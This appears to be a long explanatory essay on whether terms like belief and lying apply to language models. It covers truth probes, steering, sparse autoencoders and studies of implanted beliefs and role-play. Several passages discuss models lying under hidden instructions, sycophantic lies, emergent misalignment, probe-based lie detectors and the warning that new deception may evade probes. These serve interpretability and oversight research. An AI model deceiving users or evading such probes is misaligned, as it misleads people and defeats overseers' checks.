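# Grounding mental terms for AI models in internal evidence instead of behavior

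## Mental terms, behavior and internal evidence

Researchers often describe large language models in the words people use about one another, saying that a model believes a claim, intends a plan, deceives a user, flatters or despairs. Philosophers call such everyday words for mental states and traits folk-psychological terms. Some of them name propositional attitudes, which are states directed at a whole claim, such as believing that it is raining or wanting the rain to stop. Whether any of these words fit a network trained to predict text is disputed. One proposal is to ground them in internal evidence, so that a researcher applies a word only after finding a state inside the model that plays the role the word describes, rather than relying on the model's output alone. The tools for this come largely from mechanistic interpretability, the study of the mechanisms inside neural networks. *Understanding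 AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the field's methods and limits.

### One false answer, three descriptions

Suppose that in early 2023 a user asks a model which country holds the men's football World Cup, and the model answers "France". This is false, because Argentina had won the tournament a few weeks earlier. The model may have made a mistake, because its training text ended before the final and France had won the previous tournament in 2018. It may have lied, because instructions hidden from the user told it to mislead people who bet on football. Or it may have been playing the part of a commentator in 2019. The visible question and answer are the same in all three cases.

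The example of the outdated model comes from *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023). The paper argues that a dialogue agent has no literal beliefs or intentions, so it can neither assert a falsehood in good faith nor lie, but it can play a character who does either. The paper proposes two behavioral tests to tell which character the agent is playing. The first is to regenerate the answer many times. If the agent is making things up, its answers will differ widely in meaning, while an agent with wrong information in its weights will keep giving nearly the same answer. A deceiver's answers may be just as stable, so the second test varies the listener. A dishonest car dealer must mislead one buyer about the car's age and another about its mileage, depending on what each already knows, and an investigator who plays both buyers can catch the inconsistency.

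These tests work when the falsehood has to fit its audience. They help less with the World Cup question, because an outdated model, a model playing the 2019 commentator and a liar who tells everyone the same thing would all keep answering "France". Shanahan and his coauthors were also writing about base models, which have not been trained on human feedback, and said it was unclear how such training would affect their account.

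Whether a false answer is a mistake, a lie or acting depends on the speaker's beliefs and intentions. A liar, unlike a mistaken speaker, does not believe the answer. Lying differs from acting in what the speaker intends. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) makes this point with actors and novelists, who knowingly say false things but expect their audience to recognize fiction.

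### Davidson and Lewis on interpreting a stranger

In the 1970s, philosophers studied a similar problem, called radical interpretation, which is how to use evidence about a complete stranger to work out what the stranger believes, wants and means. Its forerunner was W. V. O. Quine's story of a translator among speakers of an unknown language, who has only their assent and dissent as evidence. Donald Davidson also restricted the evidence to behavior. Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas explain in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson* that Davidson's interpreter begins by finding out which sentences a speaker holds true in which circumstances, without yet knowing what the sentences mean. The interpreter then builds a theory of their meaning and checks it against the speaker's outward behavior.

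According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, Davidson's view is that if rival theories pass that check equally well, nothing objective determines which is right. On this view, one transcript is too little evidence to interpret the false answer, so the interpreter should collect more behavior. But if "mistake" and "lie" both fitted everything the model would ever say or do, there would be no further fact to discover about which was right.

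Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, widened the evidence. He poses the problem for an imagined man called Karl as "Given P, the facts about Karl as a physical system, solve for the rest." P covers Karl's movements, the state of every material part of him, his physical history, and what he would do in other circumstances. "The rest" is his beliefs, his desires and the meanings of his sentences. Lewis treats Davidson's problem as one part of this larger one. The solution must satisfy six principles that Lewis draws from common-sense platitudes about people. Under the principle of charity, for example, the interpreter should ascribe to Karl the beliefs he ought to have given his evidence and training. Under the rationalization principle, the ascribed beliefs and desires must give him good reasons for what he does. Lewis was asking how physical facts fix mental ones, not offering a practical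 method, and nobody has the whole of P for a human being.

Lewis relied less on internal evidence than the inclusion of the brain in P might suggest. His six principles relate attitudes to one another, to evidence and to behavior, but not to the brain, and his preferred method starts from Karl's behavior and life history. He gives internal states a clearer role in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), using the example of a mass-produced calculator, the Texas Instruments 58C. A certain hardware state of the 58C counts as having the number 6099241494 in register 17 because of its causal role in calculators of this kind. It counts as that state even in a defective unit where it has lost its usual effects. Lewis suggests treating attitudes the same way, as partial physical states named for the role they normally play in creatures of the relevant kind.

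Something close to P is available for a language model. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) calls the resulting project computational interpretation. The task is to work out a network's propositional attitudes from its structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history, together with relevant facts about its environment.

### The argument from internal access

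Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, turn this availability into an argument. Economists and decision theorists measure human belief by making honesty pay. To learn whether a person thinks P more likely than Q, they offer a choice between a dollar if P and a dollar if Q. To learn the exact degree of belief, they ask for a probability x and pay 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if the claim turns out true and 1 − x² if it turns out false. Someone whose real degree of belief is p then expects to receive

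p[1 − (1 − x)²] + (1 − p)(1 − x²).

The derivative of this expression with respect to x is 2(p − x), so the expected payment is highest at x = p, and someone who wants to maximize expected wealth does best by reporting truthfully. This incentive does not work on a language model because the model cannot receive the money, and nobody knows whether it would care about the money if it could.

Herrmann and Levinstein did not think that a model's ordinary behavior was enough evidence of what it believes. Models in 2024, as they described them, output probabilities over tokens, had no body and did no long-term planning. But researchers can read every activation in a model, change any of them, and restart the model from exactly the same state as often as they like, so they can look for belief inside it. Herrmann and Levinstein would count a mechanism as an internal representation of truth if the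 model uses it to tag a sentence as true or false and then uses the tag to work out what to write.

They also answer the objection that a system trained only to predict text cannot believe anything. People who raise this objection infer how a system works from what its training rewarded. Evolution selected for reproductive fitness, yet humans track the truth at least some of the time because doing so is useful.

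The premise that models show too little behavior to interpret is less plausible now. Shanahan and his coauthors already noted in 2023 that developers were connecting models to calculators, calendars and websites, and models now carry out long tasks as agents, so there is far more behavior to interpret. The premise that a model's internals can be examined still holds, but only for those who have the weights, and the developers of many leading models do not release them. The case for using internal evidence is still good, but the case for preferring it to behavior is weaker than it was. Herrmann and Levinstein grant that many accounts of belief require no internal representation at all, and that people successfully ascribed beliefs to one another long before anyone could examine a brain.

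Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, call the general form of this inference the Common-Sense Methodology. A researcher lists the features and functions that belief has according to common sense, and makes separate lists for desire and intention. For belief, the list might be Herrmann and Levinstein's four requirements of accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. The researcher then tests a candidate internal state against the lists and, if it satisfies exactly one, gives it that list's name. A state that met the lists for both belief and intention would get neither name.

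The method rests on representationalism, the view that having a mental state requires an internal representation with the right content and role. On the rival view, interpretationism, having a mental state consists in behaving in ways that are best explained by ascribing that state. Friedman and Duede describe the methodology in order to criticize it, and would rather start from behavior across many settings. Even if representationalism is true, the inference can fail because the list of requirements for belief omits something essential or because the experiment doesn't test those requirements.

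### Reading and changing activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. Each layer of the model updates these lists using information from earlier tokens, and the final list at the last token determines the probabilities for the next token. The activation h is the list at one chosen layer and token. It is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and a direction is a line in that space along which researchers think some property varies.

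A probe is a separate classifier that researchers train to read a labelled property from h. It has no access to the text itself. A linear probe computes the score

s = w·h + b,

where w is a list of weights as long as h, the dot stands for multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up the products, and b is a constant. A logistic probe converts the score into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−s)), and training adjusts w and b until these probabilities agree with the labels as closely as possible. Take activations of only two numbers, with w = (2, −1) and b = −1. The activation (3, 1) then scores 4, a probability of 0.98, and the activation (1, 2) scores −1, a probability of 0.27. The weights w give the direction along which the score rises fastest.

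There is a simpler way to find a direction. The researcher runs the model on examples that have the property and examples that lack it, averages the activations in each group, and subtracts:

v = mean(h with the property) − mean(h without it).

This is the difference-in-means vector. It can take the place of w in a probe. It can also serve for steering, in which the researcher adds a multiple of the vector while the model is running,

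h′ = h + αv,

and watches how the output changes. The number α sets the strength of the push, and a negative α pushes the other way. A related intervention, ablation, removes the part of h that lies along v.

Substituting h′ into the probe's formula gives a score of s + α(w·v). Unless w and v are perpendicular, steering therefore changes the probe's score at that layer, regardless of what the model goes on to write. Because this change follows from the arithmetic alone, it is not evidence that the model uses the direction. That evidence has to come from later processing and from the output.

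With probes and difference-in-means vectors the researcher must choose the property in advance. A sparse autoencoder removes that need. It is a second network that learns to reconstruct activations from a very large stock of units, only a few of which are active at a time. In its standard form it computes

f = ReLU(W₁h + b₁) and ĥ = W₂f + b₂,

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and training minimizes ‖h − ĥ‖² + λΣfᵢ. The squared term penalizes a poor reconstruction and the sum penalizes activity, with λ setting the balance. Each unit fᵢ is a feature, and the matching column of W₂ is its direction in the model's activation space. Researchers attach names afterwards, by looking at the inputs that make a feature active.

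Chalmers describes the best-known case, in which Templeton and colleagues used autoencoders to study Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. Their largest autoencoder had 34 million units, with around 100 active at once. One unit responded to text about the Golden Gate Bridge and to pictures of it, and when the researchers amplified it, the model began to mention the bridge constantly. Other bridges could also activate the unit, so the label "Golden Gate Bridge" is only approximately right.

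### Information and use

Many philosophical theories of what a mental state is about appeal, Chalmers observes, to information, to use, or to both. The information condition requires that an internal state vary with what it is said to represent. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, makes it precise with mutual information. For a state R and a feature of the world Z,

I(R, Z) = H(Z) − H(Z|R),

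where the entropy H(Z) is the average surprise in learning the value of Z, and H(Z|R) is the surprise that remains once R is known. The condition holds when I(R, Z) is above zero. If half the statements in a test set are true, H(Z) is one bit. A probe that is right 90 percent of the time on true and false statements alike leaves 0.47 bits of surprise, so its verdicts carry 0.53 bits about truth, and the activations behind them carry at least as much.

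Carrying information is an easy requirement to meet, because almost everything correlates with something. In Yetman's example, a map of Toronto carries information about the ink in stock at the factory that printed it, but no one uses that information to find their way around. The use condition therefore requires the model's later processing and output to depend on the state in a way that suits what the state supposedly represents. Someone who mops up spilled milk with the map is using it, but not in a way that suits what it represents.

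Herrmann and Levinstein sketch an example of suitable dependence for truth. A researcher shifts the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" toward the false end of a truth direction, then asks the model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain. If the model recommends the newspaper, the direction functions something like a belief. If the model produces gibberish, the result shows only that the shift damaged it.

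Testing a probe on new examples gives evidence about what information a model's activations carry, and so does checking which inputs activate a sparse autoencoder feature. Steering, ablation and causal tracing give evidence about whether the model uses that information. In causal tracing, researchers corrupt part of the input, then restore activations from a clean run one place at a time to see which of them bring back the original answer. Meng and colleagues, in work that Chalmers discusses, used it to find where GPT-J stores the location of the Eiffel Tower. By editing that layer, researchers can get a model to put the tower in Rome and even to advise visitors to fly there. But the prompt "Rome has a tower called" does not then produce "the Eiffel Tower". The edited state has the effects expected of a belief about the tower's location under one phrasing but not under another, which is weak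 support for calling it such a belief.

The more convincing experiments test whether the same internal state both carries information and affects what the network does. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on the board game Othello and used probes to read from its activations which squares held black or white tiles, which showed that the activations carried information about the board. They then altered the activations so that a square the probe had read as black now read as white, and the network's moves changed to suit a white tile. Chalmers considers the two results together stronger evidence of a propositional attitude about the board than probing alone.

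Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, used truth probes to study role-play. They had Llama 3.3 70B take on 15 historical personas, including Charles Darwin, and collected false statements that each persona would have accepted, such as that a luminiferous aether transmits light waves. They trained logistic probes on 800 true and 800 false statements and set the scale so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones 1. Fine-tuning the model on a persona's answers made it identify as that person 98 percent of the time, but the persona's false beliefs rose by only 0.05 on the truth scale. When the researchers presented such a claim as the model's own statement and then challenged it, the model stood by the claim 14 percent of the time.

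The result was different for emergent misalignment, in which narrow training on harmful material, here bad medical advice, makes a model malicious in general. In the misaligned model, falsehoods that denied or excused historical atrocities rose by 0.28 on the probe, and the model defended false claims 56 percent of the time. A more thorough method of character training fell in between on the probe, at 0.12, yet the model defended the persona's beliefs 62 percent of the time. If judged only by how often it defended its claims, this character would look at least as convinced as the misaligned model. Sturgeon and colleagues also warn against relying on probes alone, because some kinds of falsehood barely moved on the probe even though the misaligned model asserted and defended them.

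The probe may also be responding partly to how plausible a statement sounds, which is another reason to interpret its scale with care. The persona's false beliefs averaged 0.43 after persona fine-tuning, which implies a score of about 0.38 before it. Statements about the aether scored well above ordinary falsehoods even before the model took on the Darwin persona. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may track coherence or likelihood, and they use "belief" as shorthand for probe scores and behavior taken together. These two measures correlate weakly across statements (0.21). The defense rate rose from about 7 percent for statements one standard deviation below the average probe score to 27 percent for those one standard deviation above it.

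For the World Cup answer, a good truth probe could therefore help distinguish a lie from a mistake, but not from a performance, because "France" should score as false in both the lie and the performance.

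## Belief: truth probes and the requirements for a belief-like representation

A truth probe can help tell a lie from a mistake, as in the World Cup example, only if it detects what the model takes to be true and not some other property that true sentences tend to share. The earliest truth probes failed a simple check of this, and much of the later research on belief in language models is aimed at explaining why.

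### Probes that failed on "not"

In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell ran labelled statements such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly" through a language model and trained a small neural network to classify each statement as true or false from the resulting activations.

Burns and colleagues had already tried, in 2022, to do without labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search, turns each yes-or-no question into two texts, x⁺ with the answer "yes" and x⁻ with the answer "no". The probe gives each text a probability of being true, and training minimizes

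[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + [min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))]².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a claim and its denial. The second penalizes giving both texts a probability of 0.5. The method doesn't need the right answers, so it can use questions nobody can answer, such as whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars. But any rule that gives one text in each pair a probability of 1 and the other 0 has a loss of zero. For 100 questions there are 2¹⁰⁰ such rules, and only one of them picks the true text every time. A linear probe cannot express most of these rules, but it can express some of the wrong ones.

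Azaria and Mitchell's statements contained no negations, so Levinstein and Herrmann added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France" and "Penguins cannot fly". On a set of common facts, the probes' accuracy fell from over 80 percent to between 40 and 60 percent (guessing would give 50), depending on the layer and the training method. Training the probes on some other negated sentences did not fix this, and contrast-consistent search also proved fragile when the sentences included negations. The probes had apparently learned to detect something other than belief, because a model that strongly believes that Paris is in France should strongly disbelieve that it is not, as Herrmann and Levinstein point out in their later paper on standards for belief.

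Marks and Tegmark used plainer statements, such as which country a city is in, along with their negations and conjunctions. They read activations at places they had found to influence the model's output. In large enough models, the activations for true and false statements separated along a straight line, and a direction found on one topic often worked on others. But the direction for affirmative statements about cities differed from the direction for negated ones, and one explanation they considered was that models have no single truth feature.

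### Two directions instead of one

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained the failure with a second direction. Leaving out noise, their model of the activation at the end of a statement is

h = μ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P.

Here μ is the average activation, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and the polarity p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The general direction t_G encodes whether the statement is true as written. The polarity-sensitive direction t_P encodes whether the un-negated claim is true, because τ·p is +1 exactly when it is. For example, "Berlin is not the capital of France" is on the positive side of t_G because it is true, but on the negative side of t_P because "Berlin is the capital of France" is false.

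Suppose a researcher trains a difference-in-means probe on affirmative statements only. The true ones average μ + t_G + t_P and the false ones μ − t_G − t_P, so the probe learns w = t_G + t_P, apart from a factor of two. Nothing in its training data separates the two directions, because they always change together. For a negated statement the activation is μ + τ(t_G − t_P), and the score, measured from the average, is

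(t_G + t_P)·τ(t_G − t_P) = τ(|t_G|² − |t_P|²),

because the cross terms cancel. If the two directions have the same length, every negated statement scores zero and the probe can only guess. If t_P is longer, the probe gets negated statements backwards. With t_G = (1, 0) and t_P = (0, 2), for instance, a true affirmative statement scores 5. The true sentence about Berlin lies at (1, −2) and scores −3, while the false "Paris is not the capital of France" lies at (−1, 2) and scores 3. An accuracy of 40 to 60 percent is about what the formula predicts when the lengths are similar.

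In a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, a truth direction fitted to affirmative statements usually scored false negated statements above true ones. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) measured this with AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect reversal gives 0. The affirmative direction reached 0.981 on new affirmative statements and 0.079 on negated ones, where the general direction reached 0.954. The affirmative and negated truth directions had a cosine of −0.415, so they pointed partly against each other. In Bürger's model, this makes t_P about 1.6 times as long as t_G if the two are perpendicular.

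Which direction is longer depends on the layer. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, measured t_G and t_P across the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At layer 7, t_P explained about 38 percent of the truth-related variance and t_G about 9 percent. Between layers 4 and 10, a probe trained on affirmative statements ranked negated ones almost perfectly backwards. At layer 12, which Bürger's group had analyzed, each direction explained about 33 percent. In later layers t_G explained more than t_P, and the affirmative probe also worked on negated statements. In Bürger's model the variance along a direction is proportional to its squared length, so |t_G|² − |t_P|² is negative at layer 7, near zero at layer 12, and positive in later layers.

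The model may therefore first evaluate the claim without its "not" and then apply the "not". That would make t_P an intermediate result and leave t_G, in the later layers, as the candidate for belief. It would also partly answer Friedman and Duede's objection that a truth direction used in only a small share of cases would be very unlike anything in human mental life. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025), which reworks Burns's method, independently supports the decomposition. It found three perpendicular directions in Llama-2, for truth, the truth of the un-negated claim, and polarity.

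Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* that more capable models represent truth more consistently across negation. They attributed the inconsistency to the weaker models rather than to the probes. The two explanations are compatible, since a weak model might never complete the step from t_P to t_G.

Bürger and colleagues turned their model into a lie detector. According to an online summary of *Truth is Universal*, the detector identified lies that LLaMA3-8B-Instruct had generated in realistic scenarios with 95 percent accuracy, compared with 79 percent for an ordinary logistic probe and 73 percent for contrast-consistent search. A reader asked whether t_G might be a mixture of other features that could stop occurring together in new kinds of text, such as French. The reply was that the experiments could not rule this out.

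### Why belief needs four requirements

Herrmann and Levinstein proposed their requirements of accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use partly in response to these failures. A representation can meet each requirement to varying degrees, and the better it meets them, the more useful it is to call it belief-like.

Accuracy requires that the decoded verdicts be mostly right on matters where the model should have true beliefs, given its training. A model's beliefs can help explain why it performs well only if most of its beliefs about ordinary matters are true. Lewis's principle of charity would instead require the beliefs that a model ought to have on its evidence, so a model trained on bad evidence could reasonably have false beliefs. But it is hard to say which falsehoods a model should believe after training on most of the internet. Herrmann and Levinstein see the appeal of Lewis's standard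 but prefer accuracy because researchers can test it.

Coherence requires the verdicts to fit together. A model that counts "the cup is to the right of the dog" as true should also count "the dog is to the left of the cup" as true, and the same measurement should work on sentences built from simpler ones with "and", "or" and "not". This is a requirement in theories of rational belief, where degrees of belief apply to combinations of claims and must obey the laws of probability. Coherence also matters in practice, because a measurement that changes when a researcher merely rewords a sentence is measuring the wording.

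Uniformity requires that one method of decoding work for all subjects. If truth lay along the same line for cities and arithmetic but in opposite directions, the representation would fail this requirement. Herrmann and Levinstein call the requirement pragmatic. Researchers train probes on questions whose answers they know but want to use them on questions whose answers they don't, which is possible only if the same decoding works on both. A model that tracked truth differently for each subject might still have beliefs in some sense, but it would have no single representation of them.

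The last requirement, use, applies the use condition to belief. Without it, a perfect record of truth found by a probe could count as a belief-like representation even if it had no effect on anything the model wrote.

Accuracy alone cannot show that a probe detects truth, because researchers can confidently label only settled claims. Among these claims, "true" picks out the same statements as "true and easy to verify online", "accepted by scientists" and "widely believed". A probe that had learned any of these other properties would be just as accurate. Adding negated statements to the test revealed probes that ignored the word "not", but it does not reveal probes that learned one of these properties instead of truth.

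Coherence alone fails for a similar reason. Popular opinion is also roughly consistent, because people who think Paris is the capital of France reject the claim that it isn't. Herrmann and Levinstein list "believed by most Westerners" among the structures that could pass a coherence test, along with truth in some merely possible world. Combining the two requirements doesn't rule out popular opinion, and neither does uniformity, since people have opinions on every subject. To separate truth from popular opinion, researchers have to include claims on which the two differ, such as the common misconception that bats are blind.

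### Accuracy, coherence and uniformity in practice

The evidence for accuracy is good when the facts are simple and the model knows them. Vicidomini's single direction, fitted to pairs such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet", scored 0.938 on 45 pairs of well-known facts and 0.792 on CounterFact, a larger collection. We would expect a measure of belief to score lower on CounterFact, because Qwen correctly completed only 32 percent of a sample of its sentences.

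Some of the apparent accuracy in such experiments can come from the words themselves. Vicidomini normally read the activation at a final full stop. Without the full stop, the last token was the answer word. True and false statements were then slightly separable in the input embeddings (0.534 on average across six models), before the model had computed anything.

Coherence has improved since the first negation tests, but only for sentences that need little working out. Poulis and colleagues tested statements of increasing complexity about the same set of city facts. Probes classified single facts, negations and conjunctions almost perfectly by the early to middle layers. For sentences such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund", probes could detect truth only in late layers, and the probe direction never stabilized. The facts were no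 more obscure, so the difficulty lay in combining them. This is weaker evidence against belief than the negation failure was, since a person reading that sentence may also have no opinion until they have counted.

Poor transfer between prompts is more troubling. Poulis and colleagues found that probes trained on bare statements transferred poorly to statements preceded by "Is the following correct?" The question does not change what the statement claims, so a coherent measure of belief should have transferred.

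Researchers have reported seemingly opposite results on uniformity. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian and colleagues, 2025) concludes that truth directions for different tasks are close to perpendicular, and that mixtures of probes do not solve the problem. Its probes judged whether the model's own answers were correct, not whether a statement in the input was true. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) describes probes trained on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with five kinds of statement: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor") and ethical. A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the other four.

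Ying and colleagues also found that the usual way of comparing directions is misleading. An ordinary cosine gives every dimension of activation space the same weight, but activations vary along fewer than a hundred of the model's 8,192 dimensions. Disagreement between two probes along the rest has almost no effect on their verdicts. The alternative is to weight the comparison by the covariance matrix Σ of the test activations:

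cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa · bᵀΣb).

This version of the cosine explained 98 percent of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56 percent for the ordinary cosine. Two truth directions can therefore be nearly perpendicular by the ordinary cosine and still separate true statements from false ones in much the same way.

Probes trained on the five kinds of statement scored about 0.55, close to guessing, when the model changed its answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. A user's mention of a doctorate in mathematics is some evidence, so the model may have changed its mind rather than told what Ying and colleagues call a sycophantic lie. A probe trained on all the datasets did well on each of them, so a general direction does exist, but researchers found it only by including the difficult cases in training. Ying and colleagues warn that new kinds of deception may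 evade even broadly trained probes. Current probes therefore transfer well across subjects but poorly to unfamiliar situations, where researchers would most want to know what a model believes.

### Facts implanted by training

On most test sets, what the model believes matches what is true. Researchers can separate the two by training a model to believe a falsehood. If the training works, a probe for belief should classify the falsehood as true.

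In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.3 70B on 24 false claims, one at a time. For each claim, they generated 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbooks, set in a world where the claim was true, and trained the model on these together with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Some claims were plausible events from after the model's training data ended. The claim that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F was less plausible, and the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law was far less plausible still.

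The trained models used the claims in tasks that never mentioned them. For example, a model would use 450°F when asked to write code for a smart oven or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Most of the claims also persisted through four rounds of debate with another model, and under a system prompt telling the model that it had just learned something false and should reason from first principles. In a separate test on Qwen3-32B, longer reasoning made no consistent difference.

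Slocum and colleagues then trained an ordinary logistic probe on 200 true and false answers to general-knowledge questions. They counted a belief as implanted only if the probe classified the false claim as true and the original fact as false. It usually did, except for the most absurd claims. This supports the idea that the probe tracks something about the model's own view. The result is weak on its own, though, because claims merely asserted in a prompt often passed too, and the model tended to abandon those when challenged. The experiment also doesn't rule out that the probe tracks popular opinion. The training documents describe a world in which 450°F is the accepted temperature among bakers and in textbooks, so a probe for what people widely believe would also have changed its classifications.

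In a stricter test, the researchers checked whether any linear probe could tell implanted falsehoods from genuine knowledge. They implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and included 20 facts they had not implanted for comparison. For each of the 60 topics, they trained a probe on the other 59, with the implanted falsehoods labelled false, and tested it on the one left out. The probes recognized most of the implanted falsehoods, but missed all the false claims about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about plausible earlier events.

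Slocum and colleagues caution against concluding that the model secretly disbelieved the claims that the probe recognized. When they decomposed one such probe with a sparse autoencoder, they found features for hypothetical scenarios and for how normal a text seemed, as well as the expected ones for truth and falsehood. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text does, and the probe may have been detecting this difference.

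Behavior was more revealing for the claim about gravity. The model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems but called it an error when asked to criticize a text that stated it. A person who did this might be accepting the law for the sake of the exercise without believing it, and truth probes are too coarse to rule this out.

### Truth directions during a conversation

Herrmann and Levinstein left open whether a model's beliefs must also be stable over time. Human beliefs mostly persist from day to day and change for a reason. A deployed model's weights usually stay fixed, but its activations depend on everything earlier in the conversation, so the question of stability arises even within a single chat.

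Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, studied it in Gemma 3 27B. They gave the model a yes-or-no question followed by each possible answer, and a probe φ scored the activation at the answer. Their measure was the sum over questions of

φ(question, factual answer) − φ(question, non-factual answer),

which is positive when the probe favors the facts and negative when it has them reversed. They began with a short prompt announcing "opposite day", on which the model should answer every question wrongly. After a few exchanges the probe reversed its verdicts on basic science. It had evidently learned something closer to "the right thing to say here" than to "true". Lampinen and colleagues therefore retrained it with opposite-day examples included, so that it had to track the facts whichever answer the prompt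 called for.

The improved probe's classifications still changed in two longer conversations. In one, the model discussed its own consciousness. In the other, it played a spiritual guide who explained chakras and ended up calling itself a god. The probe's margin stayed positive for general science questions but became negative for questions on the topic of the conversation. The model's accuracy on general questions also fell, from 99 percent with no prior conversation to 95 percent after either one, and its accuracy on the chakra questions fell from 78 percent to zero. The chakra result is more useful than the consciousness result because questions like "Do you experience qualia?" have no settled answer.

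Lampinen and colleagues interpret these shifts as the representations following the role the model is playing, rather than as a change of belief. Persuasion can change people's opinions on one subject over a long conversation while the rest of their beliefs stay the same, but Gemma had not produced either conversation. The researchers replayed scripts from elsewhere, and a conversation that Gemma did take part in had similar effects. When a script had two models argue for and against their own consciousness, the probe's output switched back and forth with each speaker. Science fiction stories on similar themes had much less effect. The shifts were stronger in the 12- and 27-billion-parameter versions than in the 4-billion one, so larger models may not be any more stable.

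Sturgeon's persona experiments seem to suggest the opposite, because a model fine-tuned to speak as Darwin showed only a small shift on the truth probe. The two studies used different models, probes and ways of inducing the role, and nobody has yet shown which difference matters.

Other studies find that context matters. *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* (Ichmoukhamedov and Martens, 2025) found that truth probes transferred well between short conversations ending in a lie but poorly to longer ones. *How Context Shapes Truth* (Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma) measured the angle between a statement's truth vectors with and without added context in four models. The two vectors were roughly perpendicular in early layers and converged in the middle ones. Some sensitivity to context is desirable, since a model should update on new evidence. But *Truth-value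 judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) found that contexts that should not have affected a statement's truth often changed the probe's output as well.

Given these results, claims about what a probe shows should be narrower. A probe's score on a bare statement is fair evidence of how the model represents that statement on its own, but much weaker evidence of how the model will represent it at the end of a long conversation.

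### Whether the model uses the truth direction

We have some reason to expect models to use a representation of truth. True statements tend to appear alongside other true statements, and false ones alongside false ones, so a model that can distinguish the two kinds of text can better predict the next words. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel et al., 2025) shows this in a toy network. The network first memorized individual facts and only much later learned to separate true from false along a line, after which its predictions improved. In this setting, representing how reliable the surrounding text is helps the network predict, but that may not be the same as having its own view about each claim.

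Marks and Tegmark directly tested whether a model uses its truth direction. They asked the model whether a statement was true or false, shifted its activations along that direction, and found that the probabilities of the words "True" and "False" changed accordingly. This shows that the direction affects the model's verdict when someone asks for one. A belief should also affect what the model concludes about other things. Schouten and colleagues come closer to testing this. Their experiments suggest that truth directions help carry information from the context into the model's judgment of another claim.

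Ying and colleagues obtained a less favorable result. They steered Llama-3.1-8B along different truth directions while it answered 1,024 factual questions, and measured the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of a wrong answer of the same type. Steering along domain-specific directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average, which improves the odds of the correct answer by about 5 percent. Steering along the general direction lowered it by 0.07. So the direction that best meets the uniformity requirement failed this test of use, while most of the narrower ones passed. The direction specific to sycophancy did even worse than the general one. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be a sum of narrower ones, in which case a probe could read the sum even though only the narrower directions affect the output. They also note that the questions were purely factual,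 while the general direction mixed factual truth with sycophancy, so the test may have put it at a disadvantage.

The effect of steering can also depend on the conversation. Lampinen and colleagues found a direction just before the answer that, when they steered along it in an empty context, made Gemma more inclined to say "yes". The same steering worked as expected after the consciousness conversation, but made Gemma more inclined to say "no" after the chakra conversation. They had to use a different direction from the one in their main experiments, because they read that one only after the answer was in place. They therefore could not establish whether the representations that reversed influenced what the model said.

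The oven code and bakery budgets in Slocum's study look much more like effects of a belief. But the researchers had retrained the model, which may have changed many things inside it at once. To show that the behavior depends on the truth direction, someone would have to shift the retrained model's representation of the 450°F claim back toward false along that direction and see whether the oven code returned to 350°F.

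Friedman and Duede report that Goldstein and Levinstein also find the evidence on use unclear. Use has the weakest support of the four requirements, and better probes alone will not fix that. Herrmann and Levinstein contrast belief with grammar. If a researcher edits a model's representation of "people" from plural to singular, the model should expect "is" next instead of "are", which the researcher can check. A belief has no such fixed effect. Knowing which of two record players is cheaper helps an honest model recommend it and a dishonest one steer the buyer away from it, so a researcher cannot say what a belief should make a model do without some idea of the model's goal.

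## Desire and intention: Chalmers's thought log and later tests

Chalmers surveyed interpretability research in early 2025 and found that it dealt mainly with belief and knowledge and seldom with goals or other attitudes. He proposed a broader program, propositional interpretability, which would explain a model's mechanisms and behavior in terms of all its propositional attitudes, including goals, intentions and suppositions.

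### Why active concepts are not enough

Most research with sparse autoencoders is what Chalmers calls conceptual interpretability. It identifies which concepts are active in a model, such as "Rwanda" or "neuroscience". Suppose a safety monitor of this kind detects both "kill" and "humans". The model could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even if the monitor also detected "don't", its list of concepts would not show which verb "don't" applied to.

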